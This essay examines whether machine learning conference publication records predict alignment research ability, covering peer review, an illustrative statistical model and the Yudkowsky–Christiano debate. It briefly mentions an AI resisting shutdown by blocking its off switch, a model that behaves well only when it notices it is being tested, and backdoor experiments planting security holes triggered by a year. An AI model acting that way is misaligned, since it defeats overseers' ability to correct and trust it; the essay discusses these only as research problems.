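# Machine learning publication records as evidence of alignment research ability

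## What a machine learning publication record is and what it is asked to predict

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and three large general ones count for the most: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A researcher's publication record is the list of their papers accepted at these conferences, with the venue, the researcher's place in the author order and the citation count for each. People who hire, fund or mentor researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, often see a candidate's publication record first. They use it to predict how good the candidate's alignment research will be. Nobody seems to have measured directly how well this works,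 so it has to be judged from related evidence.

Suppose an alignment team has one opening and two serious applicants. One has four main-conference papers, all on image models. The other has no papers and sends a well-argued proposal for testing whether language models behave better when a prompt looks like a safety test. The team can tell from the papers that the first applicant has finished projects with co-authors, and that reviewers found the results sound and interesting enough to accept. It can't tell whether this person would pick a good question in alignment, where the questions look rather different. The team can judge the second applicant's question by reading the proposal, but can't tell from it whether the applicant can get an experiment to run. How much weight the papers deserve depends a good deal on how such papers are produced.

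### From submission to acceptance

The three conferences work in much the same way, so NeurIPS 2026 serves as the example here. Its *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of 6 May. Its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) limits the main text to nine pages and requires authors to leave their names off. Several researchers, often with submissions of their own, then review each paper. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) puts the usual number of reviewers at about three. ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 reviews for 19,525 submissions, or nearly four each.

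A NeurIPS reviewer scores a paper from 1 to 4 on each of quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Authors saw their reviews on 22 July. They could then write a rebuttal, which could include new results, but they could not revise the paper. The reviewers then discuss the paper, first with the authors and then without them. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, leads the discussion, recommends a decision and writes up the reasons for it. A senior area chair checks that decision against others. The final decision was due on 24 September, twenty weeks after the submission deadline.

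An area chair can go against the reviewers' scores. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the program chairs say they often sided with area chairs who fought for a paper the reviewers disliked, and rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious problem late in the process. One person's opinion can therefore decide whether a paper appears on a researcher's publication record.

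Most accepted papers are presented as posters, which their authors stand beside and explain to visitors. A few are designated spotlights, and fewer still are orals, which are presented as talks. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. RIKEN AIP (2025), a Japanese research centre, reports that these were 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals, so about one accepted paper in seventy was an oral. At ICML 2026, 536 of the 6,352 accepted main-track papers were spotlights (RIKEN AIP, 2026).

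ICLR's chairs, explaining their submission policies for 2027, say reviewers judge two things: correctness, meaning convincing evidence for the main claims, and significance, meaning a finding that is new, unexpected and important. They call correctness mostly objective and significance entirely subjective, and they add that research communities are "defined by their collective taste in problems and solutions". An acceptance therefore includes a judgment about the choice of problem, but that judgment reflects the machine learning community's taste, and an alignment team may want something else.

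The same chairs acknowledge that institutions use acceptances to allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, because the true impact of research often becomes visible only years later. That use has become harder to defend as the conferences have grown. Between 2017 and 2025, submissions rose from 1,676 to 12,107 at ICML and from 3,240 to 21,575 at NeurIPS, according to Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports a rise from 489 to 11,663 at ICLR over the same years. In 2026, submissions to ICML's main track nearly doubled from the year before, to 23,918, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). ICLR received 19,525 that year, and Arbuzov and colleagues give 30,709 for NeurIPS.

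Acceptance rates have changed little. ICLR's stayed between 26 and 33 percent from 2017 to 2025, and in 2026 it accepted 27.4 percent of all submissions (39 percent excluding papers that were withdrawn or that the chairs turned away without a full decision). Because submissions grew, the number of accepted ICLR papers rose from somewhere between 130 and 160 in 2017 to 5,355 in 2026. An ICLR paper from 2017 and one from 2026 look the same on a CV and faced similar odds of acceptance, but the later one went through a less settled review process. NeurIPS's chairs say that growth forced them to recruit more first-time area chairs, raised the chance of inexperienced reviewers, and made review noisier. Chance plays a large part in which papers near the cut-off are accepted.

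### What the record contains and what it leaves out

Author position looks like the most informative item in a record about the individual. By convention, the first author did most of the hands-on work and the last author supervised it, though papers often mark several people as equal contributors. Nobody outside the project checks any of this. NeurIPS lets authors reorder their names after acceptance, but not add or remove anyone. ICLR's chairs worry about "gift authorships", where a senior researcher is listed as an author on work they did not do, and have capped each author at 20 submissions for 2027. They say they find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to that many.

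A count of papers does not show how many distinct ideas they contain. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers that vary slightly on one theme. The first applicant's four image-model papers might contain four ideas or four variations on one, and an evaluator can find out only by reading them.

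Citations measure attention, which is very uneven. Su and colleagues followed 1,527 submissions to ICML 2023 for sixteen months. The papers received an average of 14.73 citations. Half received at least 4, and the most-cited paper, which had been accepted only as a poster, received 979.

The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, summarizes a career's citations in one number. It is the largest number h such that h of the person's papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 979, 20, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, because four of the papers have at least 3 citations but only three have at least 4. Someone with counts of 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0 also scores 3, so the index does not reflect the first person's 979-citation paper. The index also cannot exceed the number of papers, so for an applicant with four papers it ranges only from 0 to 4 and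 adds almost no information.

Then there is everything the list omits. Rejected work is the largest item. ICLR makes rejected papers public with the authors' names, while NeurIPS does so only when the authors ask for it, so an evaluator who cares can look up some failures and not others. Many rejected papers simply sink: *Catalyst Papers* could match only 77 percent of 36,113 ICLR submissions to an entry in a large citation database, and the missing ones were mostly rejected papers that authors had never posted elsewhere. Some of what conferences turn away is good. Of the 22 most-cited papers in Su and colleagues' sample, ICML had rejected seven. (Authors can resubmit elsewhere, so a rejected paper may still reach the record a year late.)

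A publication record omits the projects a researcher abandoned, though dropping bad ideas early is a large part of good judgement. It also does not show who had the idea for a paper, since a student may have brought the question to a supervisor or been given it by one. Since about 2025, it has also been less clear who did the work. ICLR's chairs write of AI systems producing "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot verify the claims in them, and NeurIPS does not ask authors to report basic AI help with code. A recent first-author paper is probably weaker evidence of its author's own programming than one from 2019.

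Asking applicants about their papers can supply some of the missing information. Su and colleagues had ICML authors rank their own submissions before any reviews came in. The papers that authors ranked first went on to collect about twice as many citations as those they ranked last, and the rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. This suggests that "Which of these is your best, and why?" would be a good interview question, though an applicant has more reason than an author filling in a survey to choose the paper the interviewer would like.

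### What alignment research asks of a person

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. This gap in capability causes much of the difficulty. A person can see at a glance whether an image model has labelled a cat correctly, but when a system that programs better than its reviewer writes a long piece of code, checking it for a deliberate flaw may take longer than writing it did.

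Some alignment research is experimental. For example, researchers might train a language model to write secure code unless the prompt mentions a certain year, and to insert a security hole if it does. They then put the model through ordinary safety training and count how often it still inserts the hole. If it keeps doing so, developers cannot rely on that training to remove hidden behaviour. Someone who has published on image models will recognise nearly every step, from preparing data and training the model to choosing a comparison and measuring the results.

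Other work is conceptual and overlaps less with a typical conference paper. For example, developers may want to be able to switch off a system that acts to maximise some score. The system scores nothing more once it is off, so its highest-scoring plan includes keeping people away from the switch. The developers could add a bonus to the score for being shut down. If the bonus is smaller than what the system would have scored by running, it still does better by blocking the switch, and if the bonus is larger, it does better by provoking a shutdown. If the two are equal, the score favours neither, but it also gives the system no reason to keep the switch working. The researcher has to work out, mostly on paper, whether any way of scoring avoids all three faults.

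Both kinds of work draw on two abilities that are easy to confuse. Problem choice is deciding which research question to work on, judged by how much an answer would help. Execution skill is the ability to build, run, debug, interpret and write up experiments once the question is chosen. Researchers also speak of research taste. *Research Taste*, a page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, describes it as the intuition that guides people towards productive lines of inquiry. Taste includes choosing an approach as well as a question, but problem choice is the largest part of it.

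A person can have either ability without the other. Suppose an engineer shows, with twenty repeated runs and careful controls, that a new training recipe raises the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests from 91 to 92 percent on a standard test. The numbers all reproduce, but the models pass the test by refusing anything that contains the word "bomb", so the result wouldn't change what any developer does. Now suppose a philosophy graduate sees that such tests cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test. She compares test-like prompts with ordinary-looking ones, but she doesn't notice that her ordinary prompts are three times as long and that length alone changes the model's answers. Her result is therefore worthless, even though her question was excellent. A main conference could well accept the engineer's paper but should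 reject hers.

### Three hypotheses and a missing yardstick

The first applicant's four papers might be evidence that they can choose good research problems. The hypothesis is that people who repeatedly get papers accepted have learned to recognize which questions are worth asking, and that they keep this skill when they change fields. A funder who believed this could give the applicant a grant and let them set the research agenda.

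The papers might instead be evidence of execution skill and little else. In that case, it makes sense to hire the applicant into a team where someone else chooses the research questions, and to give the applicant's own proposals no more weight than a stranger's.

The remaining hypothesis is that the record mostly reflects prestige and luck. Prestige here means standing that comes from an institution, famous co-authors or a venue, regardless of the quality of the work. A student who joins a well-known group may receive a promising problem, ample computing power and co-authors who know what reviewers like. Acceptance then depends on which reviewers the paper happens to get. ICLR's data for 2026 are consistent with this hypothesis but don't prove it. About a fifth of submissions had no author on the conference's reviewing committee, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half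 the rate of papers with such an author. Insiders may understand the process better, or their papers may be better. The chairs say that many of the papers without a committee member were plainly of low quality, but that many were excellent. For 2027 ICLR allows a newcomer only one submission without a qualified reviewer among its authors, so an applicant with no papers will depend even more on finding an established co-author.

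All of these could be partly true at once, so the practical question is how far each one is true. Answering it requires checking publication records against a criterion, which here means a measure of how good a person's alignment research turned out to be. A firm that hires salespeople can use sales, but alignment has no measure that everyone accepts. Citations are nearly circular, since they are already part of the record. Experienced alignment researchers could rate the work, but they disagree about what matters. Adoption by an AI company takes years and favours people who already work there. The outcome everyone ultimately cares about is whether the research helped to keep a system more capable than its overseers behaving as intended, and nobody can yet score that for most individual projects.

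A poor criterion can make a publication record look less or more predictive than it is. A measure's reliability is the correlation between two independent attempts at measuring the same thing. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the correlation a study observes is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between what a record measures and research ability is 0.6, and the record and the ratings of later work each have a reliability of 0.5. The study will find a correlation of 0.3. If the reliability of the ratings drops to 0.2, it will find 0.19, and a careless reader will conclude that papers hardly matter. Errors that the two measures share can raise the correlation instead. If the raters admire the same famous laboratories whose reputations helped the papers get accepted, the correlation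 rises although nobody's research is any better.

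## Arguments that the record should or should not carry over to alignment

People have mostly argued about what publication records show instead of measuring it, because there is no agreed standard for judging alignment research ability to check the records against. A small statistical model makes the arguments easier to follow, because the two sides often disagree about only one or two of its quantities.

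### An illustrative model

Give every researcher a score for their record, their problem choice, their execution skill and their prestige. The scores count standard deviations from the average, so 0 is average and roughly one researcher in six scores above 1. Then suppose that

record = 0.2 × problem choice + 0.6 × execution skill + 0.4 × prestige + noise

The weights are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones. They are based on a guess that publishing depends a lot on getting experiments to work, somewhat on where the author works, and only slightly on whether the question matters for alignment. The noise covers everything else, such as which reviewers a paper gets. The three traits are assumed to be unrelated, so each weight is the correlation between that trait and the record, and its square is the share of the record's variance that the trait explains. The squares are 0.36,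 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 0.56 and leave 0.44 for noise.

If records follow a bell curve, the tenth of researchers with the best records average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. When a trait correlates at 0.6 with the record, each additional standard deviation of record goes with an average rise of 0.6 standard deviations in the trait. The group therefore averages 0.6 × 1.755 = 1.05 standard deviations above the mean in execution skill, but only 0.2 × 1.755 = 0.35 in problem choice.

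| Trait | Weight in the record | Average in the top tenth by record | Share of that group who are also in the top tenth for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | 0.2 | 0.35 | 17% |
| Execution skill | 0.6 | 1.05 | 39% |
| Prestige | 0.4 | 0.70 | 27% |

If publication records were purely a matter of chance, every figure in the last column would be 10 percent. A team that hired on records alone would get people clearly better than average at running experiments and slightly better than average at choosing problems.

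Suppose two applicants have equally good publication records, but a work test shows that one is a much better experimenter. The weaker experimenter must have made up the difference through better choice of problems, more prestige or more luck. This effect, which statisticians call collider bias, makes strong execution a mild sign of weak problem choice among people with equal records, even though the two are unrelated among researchers in general.

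Holding the record fixed lowers the covariance between problem choice and execution from zero by the product of their correlations with the record, to −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12. It also lowers the variance of problem choice from 1 to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and that of execution from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The correlation that remains is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which is −0.12 / √(0.96 × 0.64), or about −0.15.

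That effect is weak enough that an evaluator could ignore it, but the same reasoning gives a stronger effect for prestige. In the model, when two people have the same record, the one with a standard deviation more prestige has, on average, 0.29 of a standard deviation less execution skill, because prestige contributed to their record. Four papers from an obscure department would then be better evidence of skill than four from a famous laboratory. However, famous laboratories also pick good experimenters, and the model leaves out this effect, which works in the opposite direction.

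### Why a team's own experience can mislead

Data on an alignment team's own staff can understate how well publication records predict the quality of later alignment work if the team used those records to hire. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 across all applicants but the team hires only from the top tenth by record, the correlation among its hires will be about 0.23.

This effect, called restriction of range, occurs because the hires have similar records. The standard deviation of record is 1 among applicants but only 0.411 among hires. An extra applicant standard deviation of record still goes with half a standard deviation of quality, so differences in record among hires account for a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.411 = 0.206 in quality. Everything else that affects quality varies as much among hires as among applicants, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.866. The total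 standard deviation of quality among hires is √(0.206² + 0.866²) = 0.890, so the correlation between record and quality among them is 0.206 / 0.890 = 0.23.

Noisy measurement weakens the correlation further. Written out, the rule for unrelated errors is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the record × reliability of the outcome measure)

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of a measure's reliability estimates what the correlation would be without noise in that measure. In the model, 56 percent of the variance in records comes from lasting traits, so the record's reliability is 0.56. Execution skill correlates at 0.6 with the actual record and would correlate at 0.6 / √0.56 = 0.80 with a record free of luck. The higher figure is useful for studying what papers reflect. An employer has only the actual record, luck included, so it should correct for noise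 in its ratings of later work but not for noise in the record.

Suppose the team's ratings of its researchers have a reliability of 0.5. The correlation of 0.5 across all applicants would then appear as 0.35, and as 0.15 among the team's hires. The team would need about 330 hires to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 0.15 from zero at the usual 5 percent level. A research lead who says that papers didn't predict anything among their hires may therefore be describing their experience accurately and still be wrong about applicants in general. A team would have the same experience if papers really did predict nothing, so the experience isn't evidence in favour of records either.

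### The case that experimental skill carries over

In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview from Leike's time on the safety team at DeepMind, he said the team was short of talent and wanted to recruit people with a doctorate in machine learning, or a similar background, to work on safety. The reasoning behind such advice is roughly that much alignment research now consists of experiments on models, and getting papers accepted requires experiments that survive criticism. People with strong publication records have also finished many projects, which is how research judgement develops. On this view, they arrive with most of what the work needs.

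The claim about experiments is the easiest to support. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez, who supervises alignment projects at Anthropic and outside it, gives rough weights to the qualities that matter in a collaborator. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70 percent, with 45 for speed of implementation and 25 for being able to make things work at all. Driving the project's direction counts for 20 percent, half of which is for high-level direction. Clear communication counts for 5 percent, and the remaining 5 is for qualities such as being a good teammate. A very fast collaborator can discuss an idea one day and report the next day whether it worked.

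With these weights, the record predicts well in the illustrative model. The record's correlation with a mix of unrelated traits is the sum of each trait's weight times that trait's correlation with the record, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If direction stands for problem choice, Perez's weights give (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) / √(0.7² + 0.2²) = 0.63. The correlation is 0.57 if the job needs problem choice and execution equally, 0.38 if problem choice matters three times as much as execution, and 0.2 if only problem choice matters. Two people who agree completely about how conferences work could therefore differ threefold about how well a record predicts, because they have different jobs in mind.

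Perez's weights are for highly experimental work on language models and exclude interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Perez also says that execution counts for more with junior collaborators, since the supervisor has often set the direction already. *AI safety technical research career review* describes lead roles as less focused on programming and more dependent on research taste and theoretical understanding. Perez's tips therefore support the hypothesis that a publication record is good evidence for hiring someone into a team where somebody else picks the questions, but they don't support relying on it to decide who should set a research agenda.

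Even interpretability has become more like ordinary machine learning. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes a team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards work it can check on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. But the position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how patterns in training data shape a model's internal structure, and that a shallow, empirical understanding of how AI systems develop is unlikely to keep people safe. If that's right, the amount of experimental work in alignment today is weak evidence of how much there ought to be.

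Adam Gleave, who co-founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that academic training produces sound experiments. In the discussion under *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), Gleave says that a PhD will train anyone to compare results with a baseline, repeat runs with different random seeds, and report confidence intervals. Gleave often finds these missing from safety research by people who have neither a PhD nor close mentoring from an experienced researcher. Writing for publication also adds some discipline. Perez allows two to four weeks or more to write a paper, partly because authors discover while writing that they need further experiments to make the main result clear.

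Another commenter on Gleave's essay objects that many PhD programmes teach bad methods, reward smart-sounding writing over clear explanation, and sometimes give students reasons to commit fraud. Gleave agrees that some laboratories put publishing above everything else, but has seen plenty of people with flawed advisers become fine researchers, and adds that much of this may be because PhD admissions select able people. That possibility matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to do a PhD but much less to someone reading a CV, because a record is equally informative whether the training made its owner careful or the university picked careful people.

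A better reason to discount the record's evidence about execution is that newcomers may be able to learn these skills quickly. Perez thinks most people can become good or great at them with 6 to 18 months of trying, and describes being actively bad at some, such as implementation speed, about six months into research. If so, a capable newcomer could catch up with a published candidate within a year or so, and the published candidate's head start would matter much more for a one-year contract than over a ten-year career. Perez's own rule gives papers a modest role, letting a collaborator with two or more first-author or joint-first-author machine learning papers work more independently than the default arrangements allow.

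Automation may also make publication records less informative about alignment research ability. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people should be especially optimistic about automating alignment research that they can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. If AI systems take over that work first, they will do much of the execution that a record measures best, and human researchers will spend more time on choices that it measures badly.

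### Whether finished projects teach judgement

The remaining premise, that judgement grows from finished projects, is harder to assess. Neel Nanda's *My research process* (2025) extends research taste to every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result deserves a closer look. Nanda thinks people mostly learn it, and compares this to training a neural network on very little data. How fast they learn depends on how quickly they find out whether a decision was right. Feedback comes within minutes or days for debugging code or designing a single experiment, but can take months or years for the choice of problem.

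A researcher who runs one experiment every working night sees about 250 results a year. One who finishes two projects a year sees only ten outcomes in five years, which is too few to learn much from. If half of all projects turned out well regardless of who picked them, a researcher with no judgement would still see at least seven successes out of ten about 17 percent of the time, and would probably conclude that they were good at choosing projects.

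Mentors can speed up the development of research judgement. Gleave points out that testing an idea may take six months, while an experienced mentor should have an immediate sense of how promising it is, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets weekly feedback. Nanda recommends predicting the mentor's answer beforehand and studying the cases where the prediction was wrong. This is a strong argument that someone with many papers from a good group has better judgement than a beginner. But the student is learning to predict the mentor, and a mentor in computer vision judges ideas by what works in computer vision and what interests people in that field.

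Gleave argues that, by default, a PhD is excellent training for predicting how a project will turn out and for getting ideas to work, but does very little to teach students to judge whether the result would matter for safety. The image-model applicant with four papers might therefore be very good at spotting an alignment experiment that will fail, but no better than a layperson at spotting one that will succeed without mattering for safety. An interviewer can test these two skills separately by asking what result the applicant expects from a proposed experiment, and then what a developer would do differently after seeing it.

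Nanda's post supports both sides. It describes good judgement as a fairly general skill, in which getting better at one part often helps with the others, but it also warns that research taste often translates poorly from other fields or comes with counterproductive habits. The illustrative model can show how much a general ability would matter. If problem choice and execution correlate at 0.3 instead of being independent, and the weights stay the same, problem choice correlates with the record at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, since good experimenters now tend to choose better problems. The top tenth's lead in problem choice nearly doubles, from 0.35 to 0.67. Among people with equal records, the correlation between the two abilities becomes slightly positive, at 0.07. Anyone who believes in general research ability should therefore give papers noticeably more weight as evidence of problem choice,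 provided that the ability carries over to alignment.

Much of the practical advice on research applies only where researchers can get answers quickly. Perez recommends a rule from Jacob Steinhardt, another machine learning researcher, to "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". With language models, this can mean typing a question into a chat window before building anything, and keeping most experiments under about 16 hours so that the results are ready in the morning. Perez says that project selection is also important but isn't covered in these tips.

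### Yudkowsky's case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, expects very little of people with impressive records in other fields. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to think AI much more capable than people will probably kill everyone. Most concern the technical problem, but a few near the end concern the people working on it.

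Yudkowsky argues in point 40 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that funders can't pay recognised geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. Such people earned their reputations in fields with tight feedback loops, where everyone can quickly see which results are good, and they may not do equally well without that feedback. They also chose a field in which others would recognise their talent, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere. Whatever ability alignment requires is also rare, so any given genius probably lacks it. Yudkowsky adds that they won't know where the real difficulties are, and that neither they nor the funders can tell good work from bad.

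Researchers usually solve hard problems by learning from failed attempts and trying again. Earlier in the MIRI list, Yudkowsky argues that the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone, a failure leaves nobody to try again. Researchers can learn from weaker systems, but some problems will appear only in stronger ones. Suppose a method keeps a model honest in a thousand tests, and the model is too weak to notice that it is being tested. A stronger model might notice and behave well only in the tests. A researcher used to finding mistakes through the next experiment would get no warning, because the thousand good results would look like success.

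According to point 38, almost everyone in AI safety picks problems that will yield a publishable paper and apparent success. As long as funders pay for such work, the argument goes, researchers have little reason to attempt something harder at which they will probably fail. On the same account, the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress", so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. If this is right, a publication record could even count against someone, since the people with the most papers would be those most willing to choose problems because they could publish on them.

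Some of these claims are better supported than others. The argument about feedback is consistent with what Nanda and Gleave say from experience, and neither shares Yudkowsky's contempt for the field. The argument that people choose a field for its recognition is weaker when applied to individuals. Many students go into machine learning because their university teaches it or because it pays well, and their choice is little evidence of what they would work on if they had more freedom. The argument from rarity applies to every group of people, so a funder can't use it to decide whom to prefer. Point 40 is also about geniuses from other fields in general. A machine learning researcher who moves into alignment keeps the same models and tools, and often the same colleagues, and so has less to relearn than a string theorist.

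Yudkowsky also concedes that highly talented people, especially those who are still in their twenties, genuinely interested and well read on the subject, have better odds of making core contributions than a random person. For hiring purposes this concedes quite a lot, since nobody is choosing between a talented researcher and a random person, and an interviewer can check interest and reading. But it leaves open whether papers are a good measure of talent and how much better the odds are. An increase from one in a million to one in ten thousand would be consistent with the concession but would hardly justify a large grant.

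Yudkowsky would place more hope, though still not much, in separating two kinds of payment. Funders would credibly promise a large sum to anyone who produces good alignment work, paid afterwards, and separately make advance payments to people who someone predicts may do good work later. The promised prize would reduce the need to guess from a CV, but someone would still have to recognise good work, which, according to point 38, the field cannot do. A researcher with no savings also can't work for years with only the possibility of a prize, so someone would still have to decide who gets money in advance.

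### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), responded in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. The first disagreement listed is that Yudkowsky often moves from this to a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot by studying toy models of alignment failures and by working towards standards of interpretability that nobody can yet meet.

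Deception is a good test case for this disagreement. Yudkowsky argues that many problems will first arise naturally only after AI systems have begun to deceive their overseers. Christiano replies that researchers can study such deception in advance and, if they solve it, go on to study the other problems. The experiment in which a model writes insecure code when the prompt mentions a certain year is an example of studying deception in advance. This work requires building the model, choosing the right comparison and noticing misleading results, and people with good publication records should be better than average at these tasks. If Christiano is right, execution skill is useful in alignment for the same reasons as in other fields.

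Some members of DeepMind's alignment team took a similar view. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gives anonymous comments from eight of them. Two mostly agreed that nobody can iterate on dangerous systems but called the point misleading and referred readers to Christiano's objection. The only comment on point 40, about whether funders could simply hire geniuses, was "Not sure (what have we tried?)". That is a fair question, because the point is a prediction about an experiment and cites no case of anyone running it.

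Christiano concedes several points to the other side. He agrees that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people drift towards whatever is most tractable. He also agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force anyone to solve it in time, and that some of the highest-level questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. Finally, he agrees that researchers in many other areas pick problems that are just within reach, whereas people chose alignment for its importance, with no guarantee that anyone can solve it.

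This last concession matters most for reading a CV. A person can build an excellent record by finding problems just within reach. That counts as good problem choice in most of machine learning, but in alignment it may lead them to the part of the problem that would have been solved anyway. Christiano's defence of experiments doesn't remove this worry, because he also says that researchers get no clear feedback from reality about which analogies are right. Someone has to judge whether a small model with a planted security hole resembles a future system that deceives on its own initiative, and skill at running the experiment doesn't settle that. Christiano's views therefore support giving a record weight as evidence of execution, but being cautious about it as evidence of problem choice.

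### A rival test of ability

Yudkowsky proposes a different test, which is whether someone could write a list like his from scratch and without prompting. Point 41 of the list says that reading it can't make anyone a core alignment researcher. Apparently nobody else had written such a list, and Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that nobody else could.

Christiano thinks this is wrong. He says that the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching, that its choice of important ideas reflects Yudkowsky's own interests, and that other researchers had no particular reason to make writing one a priority. He also says people were making more careful arguments elsewhere. His example is ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows), which he says describes at least ten difficulties as severe as the roughly twenty technical ones on the list, and about half of the ten aren't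 on the list. One of the eight respondents in the DeepMind survey said they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had, but didn't find the document especially useful. A commenter under Christiano's post objected to the related idea that researchers must discover the problem for themselves, saying that nobody expects this of people who work on climate change.

Another problem with the test is that nobody can check whether people who pass it go on to do better research than those who fail, because by Yudkowsky's count only one person has passed. That person is Yudkowsky himself, who admits he lacks the physical stamina to be a star researcher, so his case wouldn't tell an employer much anyway. A publication record is a crude measure, but thousands of people have one and their records vary, so someone could in principle find out how well it predicts later research quality.

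The test still has some value because it is meant to identify people who notice a flaw before anyone points it out, an ability that a list of accepted papers barely measures. An interviewer could give an applicant a plausible alignment plan, ask what would go wrong with it, and give credit for objections that aren't in the usual reading list. The philosophy graduate who noticed that tests can't distinguish a system that behaves well from one that behaves well only when tested would probably do well.

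### Which premises are open to testing

Several of the disputed claims are empirical. The simplest concerns how much alignment research is experimental. Anyone could estimate this by classifying a year's papers and job advertisements, though the result would show what employers want now, not what solving alignment requires.

A funder could test whether execution skill carries over by giving people with strong, weak and empty publication records the same alignment experiment and having judges check the anonymized results for errors. Repeating the exercise a year later would test Perez's belief that most people can catch up within 6 to 18 months. To test problem choice, the same people could rank alignment proposals before anyone had carried them out. Someone would then have to run every proposal, including those everyone ranked last, to find out whether the low-ranked ones were worse. Judges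 should rate separately whether each project worked and whether its answer was useful, because Gleave expects academic training to help people predict the first but not the second.

A funder could also test the claim about motives by offering randomly chosen researchers two years of funding on condition that they publish nothing, then comparing the questions they choose with those chosen by colleagues on ordinary grants. If the two groups chose similar questions, the incentive to publish would have less influence than Yudkowsky believes. Testing Yudkowsky's prediction about geniuses would require a list of strong researchers willing to move into alignment and a random draw to decide who gets funded. Observing only those who move voluntarily would not separate the effect of talent from the effect of being interested enough to switch.

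Existing studies of people who change field have this same problem, and their findings conflict. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that PhD applicants moving into a new discipline faced a penalty in admissions. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely than others to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact. The paper also found suggestive evidence that a recommendation letter from someone who published in the target discipline removed about three-quarters of the penalty. That finding concerns what evaluators believed, and doesn't show that applicants with such letters did better afterwards.

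*Become a better you* (2021), by contrast, compared scientists' later papers with their earlier ones and found that those who had changed direction more tended to have larger increases in citations per paper. The paper notes that a scientist may move to a "hot" field where everyone's work gets more citations. People whose early papers did badly may also have had more reason to move and more room to improve. Neither study provides much evidence about someone going from image models to language-model safety, which is a much shorter step than a change of discipline. Both also measure success by graduation, publications or citations, none of which shows whether a person picked a question worth answering.

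No one can test whether lessons from today's models will hold for systems more capable than their overseers until such systems exist. A partial test is possible each time a developer trains a stronger model, if researchers write down beforehand which findings from the older model they expect to survive and others then check. Some findings have lasted well. Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a model, were reported in 2013 and have affected neural networks of very different designs ever since. If researchers with strong publication records predicted which findings would last better than other people did, that would be direct evidence that their judgement carries over, at least from one generation of models to the next.

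## Experiments on how conferences accept papers

In the illustrative model above, noise accounted for 44 percent of the variation in publication records, but that number was a guess. Conferences can measure one source of the noise, which reviewers a paper happens to get, by sending the same paper to two separate committees. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021.

### The same paper, two committees

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and randomly split the reviewers into two committees. They divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the range of subjects. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43.

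The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* This time neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew when a second committee was also reviewing a paper. The authors knew, and had to answer each set of reviews separately. The two committees accepted the same 99 papers and rejected the same 462. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing their reviews, and the committees disagreed about the remaining 203.

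Those 203 papers are 23 percent of the total, but the rate of disagreement was higher among accepted papers. The two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. An accepted paper therefore had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other committee. The overall rate of disagreement is lower because it also counts the papers that both committees rejected, which were most of the submissions.

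If each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and they disagree about a share *d*, then

share of acceptances that the other committee would reverse = d / 2a

since every disagreement involves one acceptance, and two committees make 2*a* acceptances per paper submitted. With *d* = 0.230 and *a* = 0.227, the result is 0.51.

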